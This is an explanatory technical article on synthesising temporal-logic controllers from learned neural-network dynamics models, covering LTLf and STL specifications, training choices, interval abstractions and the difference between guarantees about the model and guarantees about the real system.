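# Temporal-logic controller synthesis on learned neural network dynamics, and whether the guarantee reaches the real system

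## The system, its model, the specification and two different claims

Temporal-logic controller synthesis automatically computes a controller from a mathematical model of a system and a formula that states how the system should behave over time. A controller is a rule that turns the system's current state (such as a car's position and heading) into the next input (such as how far to turn the wheel). The method is attractive because it also produces a proof that the controller makes the model satisfy the formula. If the model is right, an engineer doesn't need long trials to find out whether the controller works as specified.

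In their survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) observe that engineers often lack accurate models, and that the models they do have tend to be too simple or too complex to use. One alternative is to record how the system behaves, train a neural network to predict it, and run the synthesis on the network. Samari and colleagues call this the indirect approach. Direct approaches go from the recorded data to a controller or a proof without a model. The indirect approach lets an engineer use all the existing tools for known models, but the resulting proof is about the network. Samari and colleagues write that the mismatch between the network and the system "remains difficult to quantify".

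### The real system and the learned model

The real system is the process that produced the data and on which the controller will run. It may be a machine, or a simulator whose equations the engineer cannot see or cannot use. In discrete time it obeys

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + v(k)

where x(k) is the state at step k (a list of real numbers), u(k) is the input, v(k) is noise that varies at random from step to step, and f is a function that nobody has written down. The learned model has the same shape, with a network f̂ in place of f:

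x(k+1) = f̂(x(k), u(k)) + v(k)

*Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) uses a model of this kind. The model has a separately trained network for each action in a finite set, and its noise is Gaussian with a fixed covariance. An action can be more than a raw motor command. In the paper's car example, each of the seven actions switches on a feedback controller that steers the car to a given orientation.

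A neural network can learn from examples to model systems whose physics is too complicated for a short equation, or that contain components the engineer cannot see inside. Adams and colleagues also point to the record of such models in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to predict its surroundings and then trains its controller against the predictions. Synthesis is harder with a network, however, because it is a nonconvex function with many weights. Even computing exactly where the next state can land, given that the present state lies in some box, is intractable, so synthesis has to rely on bounds.

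The difference between the two functions is the model error:

Δ(x, u) = f(x, u) − f̂(x, u)

*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) uses separate symbols for the system f, the model f̂ and the mismatch Δ between them, and *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) does the same in its own notation. The problem statement of Adams and colleagues contains the network but no second function for the real system, so it cannot represent an error between the two. There can also be a mismatch in the noise. The term v(k) in the model is the engineer's assumption about the disturbances, and real gusts or sensor faults may follow a different distribution even where f̂ equals f exactly.

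### The specification as a formula: LTLf

To state a task, the engineer marks regions of the state space, for instance O for an obstacle and D for a destination. At every step each label is true or false, depending on where the state lies, so a run of the system produces a sequence of labels. Linear temporal logic over finite sequences, LTLf for short, is a language for sorting such sequences into good and bad ones. The standard example is

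G ¬O ∧ F D

Here G means "at every step", F means "at some step", ¬ is "not" and ∧ is "and", so the formula requires the system to always avoid O and eventually reach D. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, treat this "reach-avoid" task as fundamental for autonomous robots. Adams and colleagues use it for a car that must get past a stationary obstacle.

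The logic has only two basic temporal operators. X φ holds if there is a next step and φ holds there. φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ holds at the present step or a later one and φ holds at every step before that. "Eventually φ" is shorthand for "true until φ", and "always φ" for "not eventually not φ".

Some formulas change meaning when the sequence is finite. Over an infinite run, G F D ("always eventually D") requires the robot to keep returning to D forever, as on a patrol. Over a finite run, the same formula requires only that D hold at the last step, as De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. F G D ("eventually always D") then has the same meaning. If an engineer copies a patrol formula from a textbook on infinite runs, the robot will only be required to end at D.

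Adams and colleagues count a run as a success as soon as some initial part of it satisfies the formula. A car that reaches D without touching O has therefore succeeded, even if it hits O one step later. Anyone who needs safety after arrival has to specify it, for example by fixing the number of steps over which the formula applies.

### The automaton, and why the controller needs one

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the current combination of labels, and a set of accepting states. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) describes this automaton as a monitor. The automaton reads the sequence one step at a time, and the sequence satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton ends in an accepting state. Three states are enough for "always avoid O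 and eventually reach D".

| Present state | next, if O holds | next, if D holds and O does not | next, if neither holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting (start) | failed | done | waiting |
| done (accepting) | failed | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

The label sequence "nothing, nothing, D" takes the automaton from waiting to done, while "nothing, O, D" takes it to failed, where it stays even when the run later visits D.

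Synthesis pairs every state of the model with every state of the automaton and looks for a strategy that reaches a pair whose automaton state is accepting. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the full construction for infinite runs, which replaces the automaton for finite runs with a Büchi automaton that must pass through an accepting state infinitely often. The resulting controller takes the system's position and the automaton's current state as inputs, and the automaton state serves as its memory.

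The memory matters little when there is a single destination. It matters more in another task from Adams and colleagues, G ¬O ∧ F D1 ∧ F D2, where the robot must visit two destinations in either order. The automaton for this task has five states: neither visited, only D1 visited, only D2 visited, both visited, and failed. A robot halfway between the two regions that has visited only one of them should head for the other. A rule that depends on position alone cannot do this, because it would send the robot the same way whichever region it had visited.

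These automata are small because the formulas are short. For n destinations visited in any order, the same pattern gives 2ⁿ + 1 states, or 1,025 states for ten destinations. In the worst case, the number of states in a deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula (*Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces*, 2023).

### STL and its score

Under LTLf, a trajectory either satisfies the specification or does not, so a car that clears the obstacle by a millimetre gets the same result as one that clears it by a metre. Signal temporal logic (STL) works on real-valued signals instead of labels, attaches time intervals to its operators, and also gives a number for how strongly the signal satisfies or violates the specification.

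The basic statements of STL are inequalities of the form μ(x) ≥ 0, for some function μ of the state. "At least 2" becomes x − 2 ≥ 0. The robustness score of a formula then follows from a few rules:

- The score of μ(x) ≥ 0 at a given time is the value of μ(x) at that time.
- "Not φ" has minus the score of φ.
- "φ and ψ" has the smaller of the two scores.
- "Eventually φ, within the interval [a, b]" has the largest score that φ reaches in the interval.
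- "Always φ, within [a, b]" has the smallest.

A signal satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. For example, the formula F[0,2](x − 2 ≥ 0) means "x reaches 2 within two steps", and its score is the largest value of x − 2 over those steps. For the signal 0, 2, 4, the values are −2, 0 and 2, so the score is 2. The signal 0, 1, 2.01 also satisfies the formula, but its values are −2, −1 and 0.01, so it scores only 0.01. The score of a conjunction is the lowest score among its parts. If the engineer adds "and x always stays at or below 5", the first signal scores 2 on the old part and 1 on the new part, so it scores 1 overall.

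Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, show that if a formula has score r on a signal, then any other signal whose values of μ differ from the original's by less than r at every instant gets the same verdict. If the score is negative, the margin is its absolute value. The signal 0, 2, 4 still passes if every value drops by 1.9, but the signal 0, 1, 2.01 fails if its last value drops by 0.02. The theorem derives from the work of Fainekos and Pappas, whose 2009 paper, *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, illustrates the point with two signals that must climb above 10 within two time units of any drop below −10. One of them "barely" does so, and a little bounded noise is enough to make it fail.

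The score can mislead an engineer who reads it as a safety margin. It depends on how the engineer writes the inequality. Rewriting x − 2 ≥ 0 as 100(x − 2) ≥ 0 leaves the requirement unchanged but raises a score of 0.01 to 1. The score also doesn't measure how much delay the signal can tolerate. The signal 0, 2, 4 has a comfortable score, but if it starts two steps late, it stays at 0 for the whole window and fails. Donzé and Maler define a separate time robustness for this reason.

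On sampled data, the score covers only the sampled instants, so a fast car can cross a thin obstacle between two steps without affecting the score. Fainekos and Pappas rule this out by requiring dynamics under which the signal travels no farther between samples than the score allows. An LTLf formula over a discrete-time model also leaves the time between steps unchecked.

### Where the logics came from

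Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic into computer science in 1977 to specify how concurrent programs should behave, as Maler (2010) recounts in *Amir Pnueli and the Dawn of Hybrid Systems*. The original framework assumed time without durations, discrete states and a yes-or-no verdict. Later work dropped these assumptions one by one. Metric temporal logic put time bounds on the operators. In *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, Maler and Nickovic (2004) added inequalities over real numbers to a related logic, producing STL, which they used to monitor simulations of circuits and other continuous systems. A typical requirement, from a later paper by Maler and Nickovic, is that after a trigger a signal must fall below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The robustness scores of 2009 and 2010 replaced the yes-or-no verdict with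 a degree of satisfaction.

LTLf interprets the formulas of Pnueli's linear temporal logic over finite sequences. Researchers in planning and business-process modelling had long used the formulas this way, with little discussion of how it changed their meaning, until De Giacomo and Vardi set out the logic and its expressive power in 2013. Its practical advantage is that its formulas can be translated into finite automata. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) shows how to translate formulas about infinite runs, once they are in a normal form, in linear time into an extension called LTLf+, so that tools for finite automata can also be used for patrol tasks.

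### Two claims

Suppose we have a system, a model of it and a formula φ, and a synthesis program returns a controller. Two different claims about this controller sound almost the same.

The model claim: when the controller runs on the learned model, the run satisfies φ (with probability at least p, if there is noise).

The system claim: when the controller runs on the real system, the run satisfies φ (with probability at least p, if there is noise).

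Adams and colleagues prove the model claim. For each starting state, their method computes a lower and an upper bound, and their main theorem establishes that the probability of satisfying φ lies between them. In the car example, they sort the starting states by whether the lower bound reaches 0.95. That bound applies to a process made up of trained networks plus Gaussian noise. In their conclusion, they accurately describe the result as provably correct strategies for neural network dynamic models, but that qualifier is easy to drop in a summary, and "provably correct strategies" alone sounds like the system claim.

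A car buyer wants the system claim. The model claim does not imply it, because f and f̂ may differ at the states the controller visits. Deriving the system claim from the model claim requires a premise about Δ, which computation on f̂ alone cannot establish.

### Three things called robustness

Researchers use "robust" for at least three kinds of protection, so a reader may assume a third kind when researchers have honestly described a method as robust because it provides the other two.

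The STL score measures how far a particular signal is from violating the specification. If the network predicted the signal, the score is a property of that prediction.

Another is protection against the errors of a finite abstraction. To make synthesis computable, Adams and colleagues divide the state space into cells. Different states in one cell can move to different places, so the method gives each transition between cells a range of probabilities, producing an interval Markov decision process. It then picks the strategy that does best under the worst probabilities those ranges allow. They describe the strategy as robust to uncertainty from discretisation and from "dynamics approximation". The second phrase refers to the linear functions that bound the network inside each cell, not to how well the network approximates the real system. As the cells shrink, the gap between the lower and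 upper bounds narrows, and in the limit the answer is exact for the network, but Δ does not change.

Protection against model error is the last of the three, and the only one that bears on the system claim. An engineer can fully achieve the other two without it. For example, suppose the task is "x reaches 2 within two steps", the network predicts 0, 2, 4, and the abstraction is perfect. If the real system moves at only 40% of the predicted speed, x takes the values 0, 0.8, 1.6, and the task fails with a score of −0.4.

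A high score is still useful here. Fainekos and Pappas note that if all signals of a system stay within δ of a nominal signal, and the nominal signal has a score above δ, then all of them satisfy the formula. A score of 2 therefore allows much more deviation than a score of 0.01. But the score doesn't measure how far the real system will deviate, so δ has to come from data or assumptions about that system.

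### The order of the work, and what each route can promise

In a fixed order, the engineer states the task, collects data and trains the model, synthesises a controller on the model, extends the guarantee to the real system if possible, and tests the result. Different steps support different kinds of claims.

A guarantee that holds with certainty covers every run that the assumptions allow. A probabilistic guarantee gives a lower bound on the chance of success, calculated from a stated distribution of the noise. Yin and colleagues choose between these two according to the model. Without disturbances, only one planned path needs to satisfy φ, but if there are disturbances of unknown probability, every path must satisfy it. If the probabilities are known, φ must hold with probability at least 1 − ε. A statistical guarantee comes from a finite sample of real behaviour, and it holds for new cases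 only to the extent that they resemble the sample.

| Route | Claim it supports | Kind of guarantee | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low prediction error after training | neither | none | – |
| Synthesis on a finite abstraction of the network | model claim | certain without noise, probabilistic with it | correct bounds on the network |
| Optimising the STL score on the model | model claim | certain for the planned trajectory, without noise; none if the search finds no positive score | correct evaluation of the score |
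| Bounding the model error from smoothness | system claim | certain, or probabilistic with noise | a correct limit on how fast the error can change |
| Using the model's own estimate of its uncertainty | system claim | probabilistic | an estimate that is right |
| Calibrating the model error on fresh data | system claim | statistical | new cases like the calibration cases |
| Repeated trials of the finished controller | system claim | statistical | starting states and disturbances like those in the trials |
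| Searching for a failing run | system claim | none if the search comes up empty | – |

Samari and colleagues similarly sort data-driven guarantees into statistical ones, ones that follow from smoothness, and ones that exploit known structure, such as a larger state always leading to a larger next state. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) tests a finished controller on randomly drawn starting states and disturbances, records how badly each run violates a reach-avoid task, and uses the results to bound the violation in the next run. This last step relies on conformal prediction, which requires new runs to come from the same source as the old ones.

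That condition is harder to meet for the error of a model, because a new controller tends to take the system into regions with little data. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* therefore weights its calibration data instead of treating every point alike. Falsification, the search for a failing run, guarantees nothing when it finds none, and Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, class it among the methods with weaker guarantees than verification. However, a single failing run on the real system refutes any claim that all runs succeed.

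A full argument for the system claim usually combines two of these routes, and their chances of failure add up. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, for example, calibrates the size of Δ over a fixed number of steps, then designs a controller that tolerates errors of that size. Suppose a controller satisfies φ with probability at least 0.95 whenever the model error stays under some bound, and calibration shows that the error stays under that bound for the whole run with probability at least 0.95. The system claim then holds with probability at least 0.90.

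## Collecting data and training the model

Before running a synthesis program, the engineer decides which transitions to record, what the network should predict, how long a time step lasts and which errors training should penalise. These decisions determine how large the model error is, and sometimes whether synthesis can use the network at all.

### Where the data come from

The training data is a list of transitions, each consisting of a state, an input and the next state. The simplest way to collect them is to apply random inputs. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, start a simulator many times, draw every input uniformly from the allowed range and record the resulting transitions. In their tasks, which include balancing a pole on a cart and moving a robot arm to a point, random sampling worked as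 well as methods that balance exploration against the use of existing knowledge, and sometimes better.

Random inputs also show how each input affects the system, which data collected under an existing controller may not. Suppose the real system is x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u(k) and its controller always applies u = −2x. Noise aside, the next state is then always 0, so a network that always outputs 0 fits the data perfectly, even though the real next state depends on u.

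Random inputs seldom take the system where a good controller would. A car steered at random is unlikely to drive around an obstacle and reach its destination. Liu, Nishioka and Belta (2021), in *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore use random inputs only for the first round. They train a model on that data, train a controller on the model, run the controller on the real system, add the new transitions to the dataset and repeat. As the controller improves, it reaches more of the states that matter for the task, and the data from those states improves the model used to train the next controller. Since a half-trained controller can wreck a machine, Liu and colleagues correct its inputs with a safety filter computed from the learned model, and stop the run if the state gets too close to an unsafe region. The first round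 runs without the filter because no model exists yet.

In data from a running controller, inputs are correlated with past noise because the controller reacts to a state that the noise has affected. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) warns that a network trained on such data can reproduce the effects of the noise instead of isolating the dynamics. One-step training largely avoids this problem if the noise is independent from step to step and the sensors measure the full state, since the current input then depends only on earlier noise. A steady crosswind is worse because the controller always steers against it, and the network may attribute the wind's effects to the steering. Adding small random variations to the controller's inputs helps with this problem and with the one in the u = −2x example.

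The final controller differs from the ones that produced the data, however many rounds the engineer runs. *Beyond Constant Parameters* (2025), which trains models for predictive control, lists among its main limitations that the states and inputs met in use drift away from those in the training set, a problem known as distribution shift. Synthesis on a finite abstraction needs data with even wider coverage, because it computes a strategy for every cell of the region, including cells that no recorded run entered.

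### What the network outputs

The network of Kapoor and colleagues outputs a single prediction of the change in the state over one step. They considered predicting the mean next state sufficient because much of the noise in their case studies does not vary over time.

In the car model of Adams and colleagues, the Gaussian noise has a variance of 0.1 for each position coordinate and 0.01 for the heading, at every state and under every action. Keeping the variance fixed helps synthesis because the probability of landing in a suitably aligned cell then has a closed form. But the model can't represent a road that is slippery only in places.

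An engineer who estimates the fixed covariance from the gaps between predicted and recorded next states mistakenly counts model error as noise, but model error can accumulate faster over a run. Over ten steps, independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.32 because the errors partly cancel, while a model error of 0.1 in the same direction at every step adds up to 1.0.

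A network can instead output a distribution whose spread depends on the state and input. Liu and colleagues do this even though they assume the real system has no noise, because with a deterministic model "an inaccurate model is given full confidence". They use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen nodes each time the network runs. They run the network repeatedly on the same state and input, and use the covariance of the predictions as the model's uncertainty. This covariance is meant to represent ignorance of the system rather than noise in it, but it may not do so correctly. The same is true of the uncertainty from Bayesian networks and deep kernels.

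### The time step

The state hardly changes over a short step, so the next state is easy to predict. But a ten-second manoeuvre takes 1,000 steps of 10 milliseconds, and each prediction starts from the previous one. *RigidFormer* (2026), which presents a learned simulator of rigid objects, describes the same trade-off, in which smaller steps over a fixed period mean more calls to the network and more accumulated error.

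Suppose a network gets a car's speed wrong by 0.01 m/s and also makes a fitting error of 0.001 m per step, whatever the step length. If all the errors point the same way and simply add up, the result over ten seconds is:

| Step length | Error per step | Steps | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.011 m | 10 | 0.11 m |
| 0.01 s | 0.0011 m | 1,000 | 1.1 m |

The short-step model looks ten times better on single steps and is ten times worse over the manoeuvre.

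Steps can also be too long. Under the sampling theorem, capturing a signal requires sampling at more than twice its highest frequency. Below that rate, fast motion appears in the data as slow motion that never happened. But sampling everything at the fastest rate wastes data on the slow parts of the system. Nhu, Son and Lin (2025), in *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control*, therefore give the network the step length as an extra input and train it on a mixture of lengths. The trained model covers a gap of 30 milliseconds in one prediction, where a fixed-step model would need at least twelve. With the same number of training samples, it outperformed fixed-step models across different observation rates on a range of simulated control tasks.

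A finite abstraction limits how short the time step can be. A car moving at 1 m/s with a time step of 0.01 s crosses only a tenth of a 0.1 m cell per step. If a program computes transitions from the cell centres alone, every cell leads only to itself, and the abstract car never moves. A sound abstraction accounts for every point in the cell, so it also has a transition to the next cell, but it keeps the transition back to the same cell. In the worst case, the abstract car takes that transition forever, so synthesis can't prove "eventually reach D". The transition disappears once the car crosses a full cell per step, which requires steps of at least 0.1 s or cells no wider than 0.01 m. Gaussian noise reduces the problem because every step then has some chance of leaving the cell.

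### One-step and multi-step training

One-step training minimises the sum of ‖x(k+1) − f̂(x(k), u(k))‖² over the recorded transitions. Multi-step training feeds the network's predictions back into it for H steps, using the recorded inputs, and penalises the error at each step. A direct multi-step predictor fits a separate map for each number of steps ahead, without feeding predictions back.

*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that for linear systems, whether multi-step training is the better choice depends on what the sensors measure, even though synthesis chains predictions. If the sensors measure the whole state, a one-step model can be exactly right, and one-step training gives the lowest prediction error as the data grow. With N data points, the squared error falls as 1/N for both one-step models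 and direct predictors, but the part that comes from the inputs is H times larger for the direct predictor, which has many more coefficients to fit. One-step training also often led to a lower control cost than the multi-step loss. If the sensors miss part of the state, for example by measuring position but not velocity, no one-step model of the measured quantities can be exactly right, and a direct predictor can have much less bias.

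Multi-step training also needs more data. *Least-Squares Multi-Step Koopman Operator Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that each recorded trajectory supplies only one training sample for the direct map.

Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response*, train a neural network to predict the temperatures of eight zones in a simulated apartment building. A controller must keep these temperatures between 19 and 24 °C. They narrow this band from both sides by a margin calibrated separately for each step ahead to cover the model error with probability 0.99. The band is five degrees wide, so a margin above 2.5 °C leaves no allowed temperatures. For predictions six steps ahead, raising the weight of the multi-step loss from 0.25 to 4 cut the average margin at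 the last step from 2.546 to 2.358 °C. The number of settings that left a usable band at every step rose from 0 to 14 out of 16.

Synthesis on a finite abstraction needs a one-step map, because the strategy chooses a new input and the automaton reads new labels at every step. This requirement rules out most direct multi-step predictors, but the engineer can still train a one-step network with a multi-step loss.

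### Architecture and known physics

The most accurate network may be one that no tool can analyse. Adams and colleagues' method accepts feed-forward networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activation functions, because it relies on linear bounds on the network in each cell. They leave recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, to future work. Their car model has four hidden layers of 50 neurons for each action, and the largest model in the paper has five layers of 100.

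Xu and colleagues use a Transformer, the architecture behind language models, and feed it the last ten values of 15 quantities. A finite abstraction would have to include those past values in its state, which would then have 150 dimensions, and even two cells per dimension would make 2¹⁵⁰ cells. They measure the network's error on data partly because they consider tight analytical bounds on such a network difficult to obtain. The engineer may therefore have to choose between a small network that allows a proof and a more accurate one that doesn't. The small network makes the model claim easier to establish, but its larger model error makes the system claim harder to establish.

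Using known physics can narrow this gap because the network has less to learn. Liu and colleagues assume that the input enters linearly, so that x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + g(x(k))u(k), and train separate networks for f and g. This structure also lets a standard solver compute the safety filter quickly. If the assumption is wrong, for instance because the motor saturates, more data won't remove the resulting error.

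Another option is to write down the known equations and add a small network for the rest. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic*, use this form for a different purpose. Their equations are complete except for some parameters, and the added network only smooths the search for parameter values that satisfy an STL formula. Training keeps the network small, and the final verification leaves it out. If the network stands for missing physics, however, an engineer has to verify the equations and the network together.

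### What a held-out loss measures

After training, the engineer usually checks the network on transitions kept out of the training set. If the noise has mean zero and is independent of the state and input, the expected squared loss on them is

average of ‖Δ(x, u)‖² + variance of the noise

where the average runs over states and inputs distributed like the data. A high loss may therefore come from noise alone, and a low one leaves the largest error open. Suppose a network is off by 0.01 on 999 held-out points and by 1 on the last. Its average squared error is about 0.0011, the same as that of a network that is off by 0.033 everywhere. The second network may be accurate enough for a car passing half a metre from an obstacle. The first is not, if the bad point lies on the car's path.

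Held-out data also cannot measure the model's error in regions they don't cover. Kapoor and colleagues, like most practitioners, set aside part of the same dataset, so the held-out data probably miss any region that the training data missed. A controller can make this worse. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes how planners favor regions where the model is too optimistic, so better average accuracy does not prevent failures at the points the planner picks.

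A model with lower held-out error can even lead to worse control. Pagadala (2026), in *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain*, trained networks to predict the firing rate of 64 simulated neurons that respond to light, and a controller used the predictions to choose the light level. The neurons' sensitivity to light varied, and the controller could not observe it. Training for up to 10,000 passes through the data instead of 900 reduced the held-out error from 1.61–1.85 Hz to about 1.4 Hz. But the controller's tracking error rose from 1.305 to 1.886 Hz at normal sensitivity, and from 2.611 to 4.467 Hz at 1.4 times normal sensitivity.

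Pagadala traced this to the network's estimate of how strongly the light acts, which did not track the hidden sensitivity closely enough. When the network received a running estimate of the sensitivity as an extra input, longer training improved control. A second experiment on fresh simulated populations confirmed this, though the effect almost vanished under heavy noise.

### Training the model for control

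Researchers call this gap between prediction accuracy and control performance "objective mismatch". One response is to let the control task influence how the model is trained. Xu and colleagues compare two methods on the building task. In the conventional method, they train the network to predict, freeze it and then use it to train a controller. In the joint method, they continue to train the network together with the controller, on a loss that combines prediction error, temperature violations and the electricity bill.

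| Result | Train, then freeze | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for model error, first step | 1.665 °C | 1.149 °C (mean) |
| Certified probability of staying within limits for one step, median | 0 | 0.814 |
| Settings with a usable band, 4 steps ahead | 16 of 16 | 76 of 80 |
| Settings with a usable band, 8 steps ahead | 16 of 16 | 4 of 80 |

Half a degree matters this much because the margin comes off both ends of the band. The remaining band, which has to hold all eight zones, is 1.7 degrees wide in the conventional case and 2.7 in the joint one. The control task may not explain all of the improvement, though. The jointly trained network also had a one-step prediction loss, while the conventional one had only a multi-step loss. That difference alone would favour the joint network at the first step and the conventional one at later steps.

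Joint training also carries a risk for proofs about the model, because it can lower the loss by making the model's predictions more favourable as well as by improving the controller. Xu and colleagues had to explicitly prevent the model from predicting negative electricity use, which was one such shortcut. In a test without safety margins, with settings chosen to push temperatures to their limits, the jointly trained controller broke the limits by 277 degree-hours in a week, compared with 55 for the conventional controller. Neither controller broke the limits when the margins were used.

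Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Smart Predict-Then-Control*, report a similar trade-off on a simulated quadrotor in wind, with a parametric model. The model fitted for prediction had a mean squared prediction error of 0.0015 and a tracking error of 0.199 m. Their control-aware version had a higher prediction error, 0.0026, but a lower tracking error, 0.060 m. It also received a preview of the estimated wind, so the training method doesn't explain the whole improvement. A rival method, which adjusts the model and the controller directly to reduce the tracking cost, had the highest prediction error in the test, 0.0028, but a tracking error of 0.084 m. Adding a control penalty to the prediction loss raised the tracking error to 0.376 m.

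A jointly trained model suits the task it was trained for, so an engineer who later changes the temporal-logic formula may have to train the model again. Kapoor and colleagues say that one advantage of ordinary learned dynamics is that the same model can serve many tasks in the same environment.

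## Synthesis on a finite abstraction of the network

After training, the network's weights are fixed, so finding a controller for it requires only computation. But the state can take infinitely many values, and a program cannot list an action for each one. Adams and colleagues therefore divide the state space into cells and compute one action for each combination of cell and automaton state. They use a range of probabilities for each transition between cells.

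### Enclosing the network on a cell

The engineer chooses a bounded region in which the system must stay and lays a grid over it. The grid lines have to follow the borders of the labelled regions, so that every cell lies wholly inside or wholly outside the obstacle. Everything beyond the bounded region becomes one extra cell that the system can never leave, so a run that enters this cell before completing the task fails.

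For each cell and action, the program bounds where the network sends the states in that cell. Working neuron by neuron, it builds two linear functions, one that bounds the network's output from below throughout the cell and one that bounds it from above. A ReLU neuron outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z keeps the same sign throughout the cell, the neuron is already linear there. If z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) is an upper bound on the neuron's output, and the constant 0 is a lower bound.

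Take a network with one such neuron on the cell [0, 1]:

f̂(x) = 1.2 + 0.5x + 0.4 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

The neuron's input runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5x. The network's prediction therefore lies between 1.2 + 0.5x and 1.2 + 0.7x, which places it in [1.2, 1.9] for every state in this cell.

In a deeper network, the program passes these bounds on to the next layer, and the slack from every bent neuron accumulates. Interval bounds, which keep only the smallest and largest value of each neuron, take less computation but ignore how the neurons' outputs are related. Suppose two neurons both output x on [0, 1] and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, and linear bounds give exactly 0, but interval bounds give [−1, 1]. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022)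 tested a milder simplification on a 64-neuron pendulum network, using 120 cells. It computed the linear functions but then used only their extreme values in each cell. This lowered the provable safety probability from 0.995 to 0.468.

### From the enclosure to transition probabilities

The noise spreads the next state around the network's prediction. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and the target cell is [1, 2]. If the network predicts m, the probability of landing in the target is

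Φ((2 − m)/0.5) − Φ((1 − m)/0.5)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. This probability is largest when m lies at the centre of the target and falls as m moves away. The enclosure [1.2, 1.9] contains the centre, 1.5, which gives Φ(1) − Φ(−1) = 0.683. The point farthest from the centre is 1.9, which gives Φ(0.2) − Φ(−1.8) = 0.543. The abstraction therefore records the interval [0.543, 0.683] for this transition.

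With several state variables, the program changes coordinates so that the noise is independent in each coordinate and has variance 1. The probability of landing in a box is then a product of one-dimensional terms like the one above. At each corner of the starting cell, the values of the two linear functions bound a small box, and the convex hull of these corner boxes contains every prediction the network can make from the cell. Adams and colleagues enclose the hull in one larger box so that the program can find the nearest and farthest points separately in each coordinate. This box also contains points that the network never predicts, which widens the intervals. For targets that overlap the box, they instead compute the lower probability from the corners of the hull, which is slower but gives a tighter bound.

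These shortcuts matter because the number of transitions grows with the square of the number of cells. With 10,000 cells and seven actions, there are 700 million transitions. Many target cells lie in the same direction from the box and share nearest and farthest points, so the program finds these points once for the group and then only evaluates a formula for each target.

Adams and colleagues make no allowance for model error, the difference between the network and the real system. An engineer who knew a bound on that error could widen the enclosure by that amount at this step. Other researchers build similar abstractions from deep kernel models, which provide uncertainty estimates with their predictions.

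### The best worst case

The cells, the actions and the probability intervals make up the interval Markov decision process, or IMDP. The program pairs each cell with each automaton state. The car task has about 10,000 cells and three automaton states, which gives about 30,000 pairs. The program then looks for the strategy with the highest worst-case probability of reaching a pair whose automaton state is accepting.

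It starts by giving all such pairs the value 1 and all others the value 0. Then it repeatedly updates every pair s that is not accepting:

p(s) ← max over actions a of [ min over γ of Σ γ(s′) p(s′) ]

Here γ is any probability distribution over the next pairs s′ that respects the intervals for s and a. Researchers describe the minimum as the choice of an adversary who wants the task to fail. The adversary gives every successor its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to successors in increasing order of value, raising each to its upper bound before moving to the next.

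Suppose that from some pair, action a has these intervals:

| Next | Interval | Adversary's choice | Most favourable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal | [0.54, 0.68] | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| obstacle | [0.01, 0.10] | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| stay | [0.25, 0.40] | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The lower limits add up to 0.80, leaving 0.20 to distribute. The adversary adds 0.09 to the probability of reaching the obstacle, which brings it to its upper limit, and the other 0.11 to the probability of staying. Successive updates give 0.54, 0.734, 0.804 and 0.830, converging to the solution of p = 0.54 + 0.36p, which is 0.54/0.64 = 0.844. With the most favourable choice, the same calculation gives 0.68/0.69 = 0.986, so the satisfaction probability from this pair lies in [0.844, 0.986].

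The gap between these numbers comes from the width of the cells and the slack in the linear bounds. Learning error doesn't contribute to it, because the program uses the network's exact weights. A badly trained network could therefore have a smaller gap than one that matched the real system perfectly.

Suppose another action, b, has intervals [0.30, 0.90] for the goal, [0, 0.10] for the obstacle and [0.10, 0.60] for staying. Its worst case is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, and its best case is 1. The program chooses a because its worst case, 0.844, is higher, although b may well be the better action on the network.

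The upper bound that Adams and colleagues report applies only to the strategy they chose. If it falls below the required 0.95, that strategy misses the requirement, but another might meet it. In their car experiment, some cells that had provably missed the requirement later met it, because a finer grid tightened the intervals and the program switched to different actions. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) computes an upper bound that applies to every strategy, by maximising over the actions as well as the allowed probabilities. If that bound is below 0.95, no controller can meet the requirement on the model.

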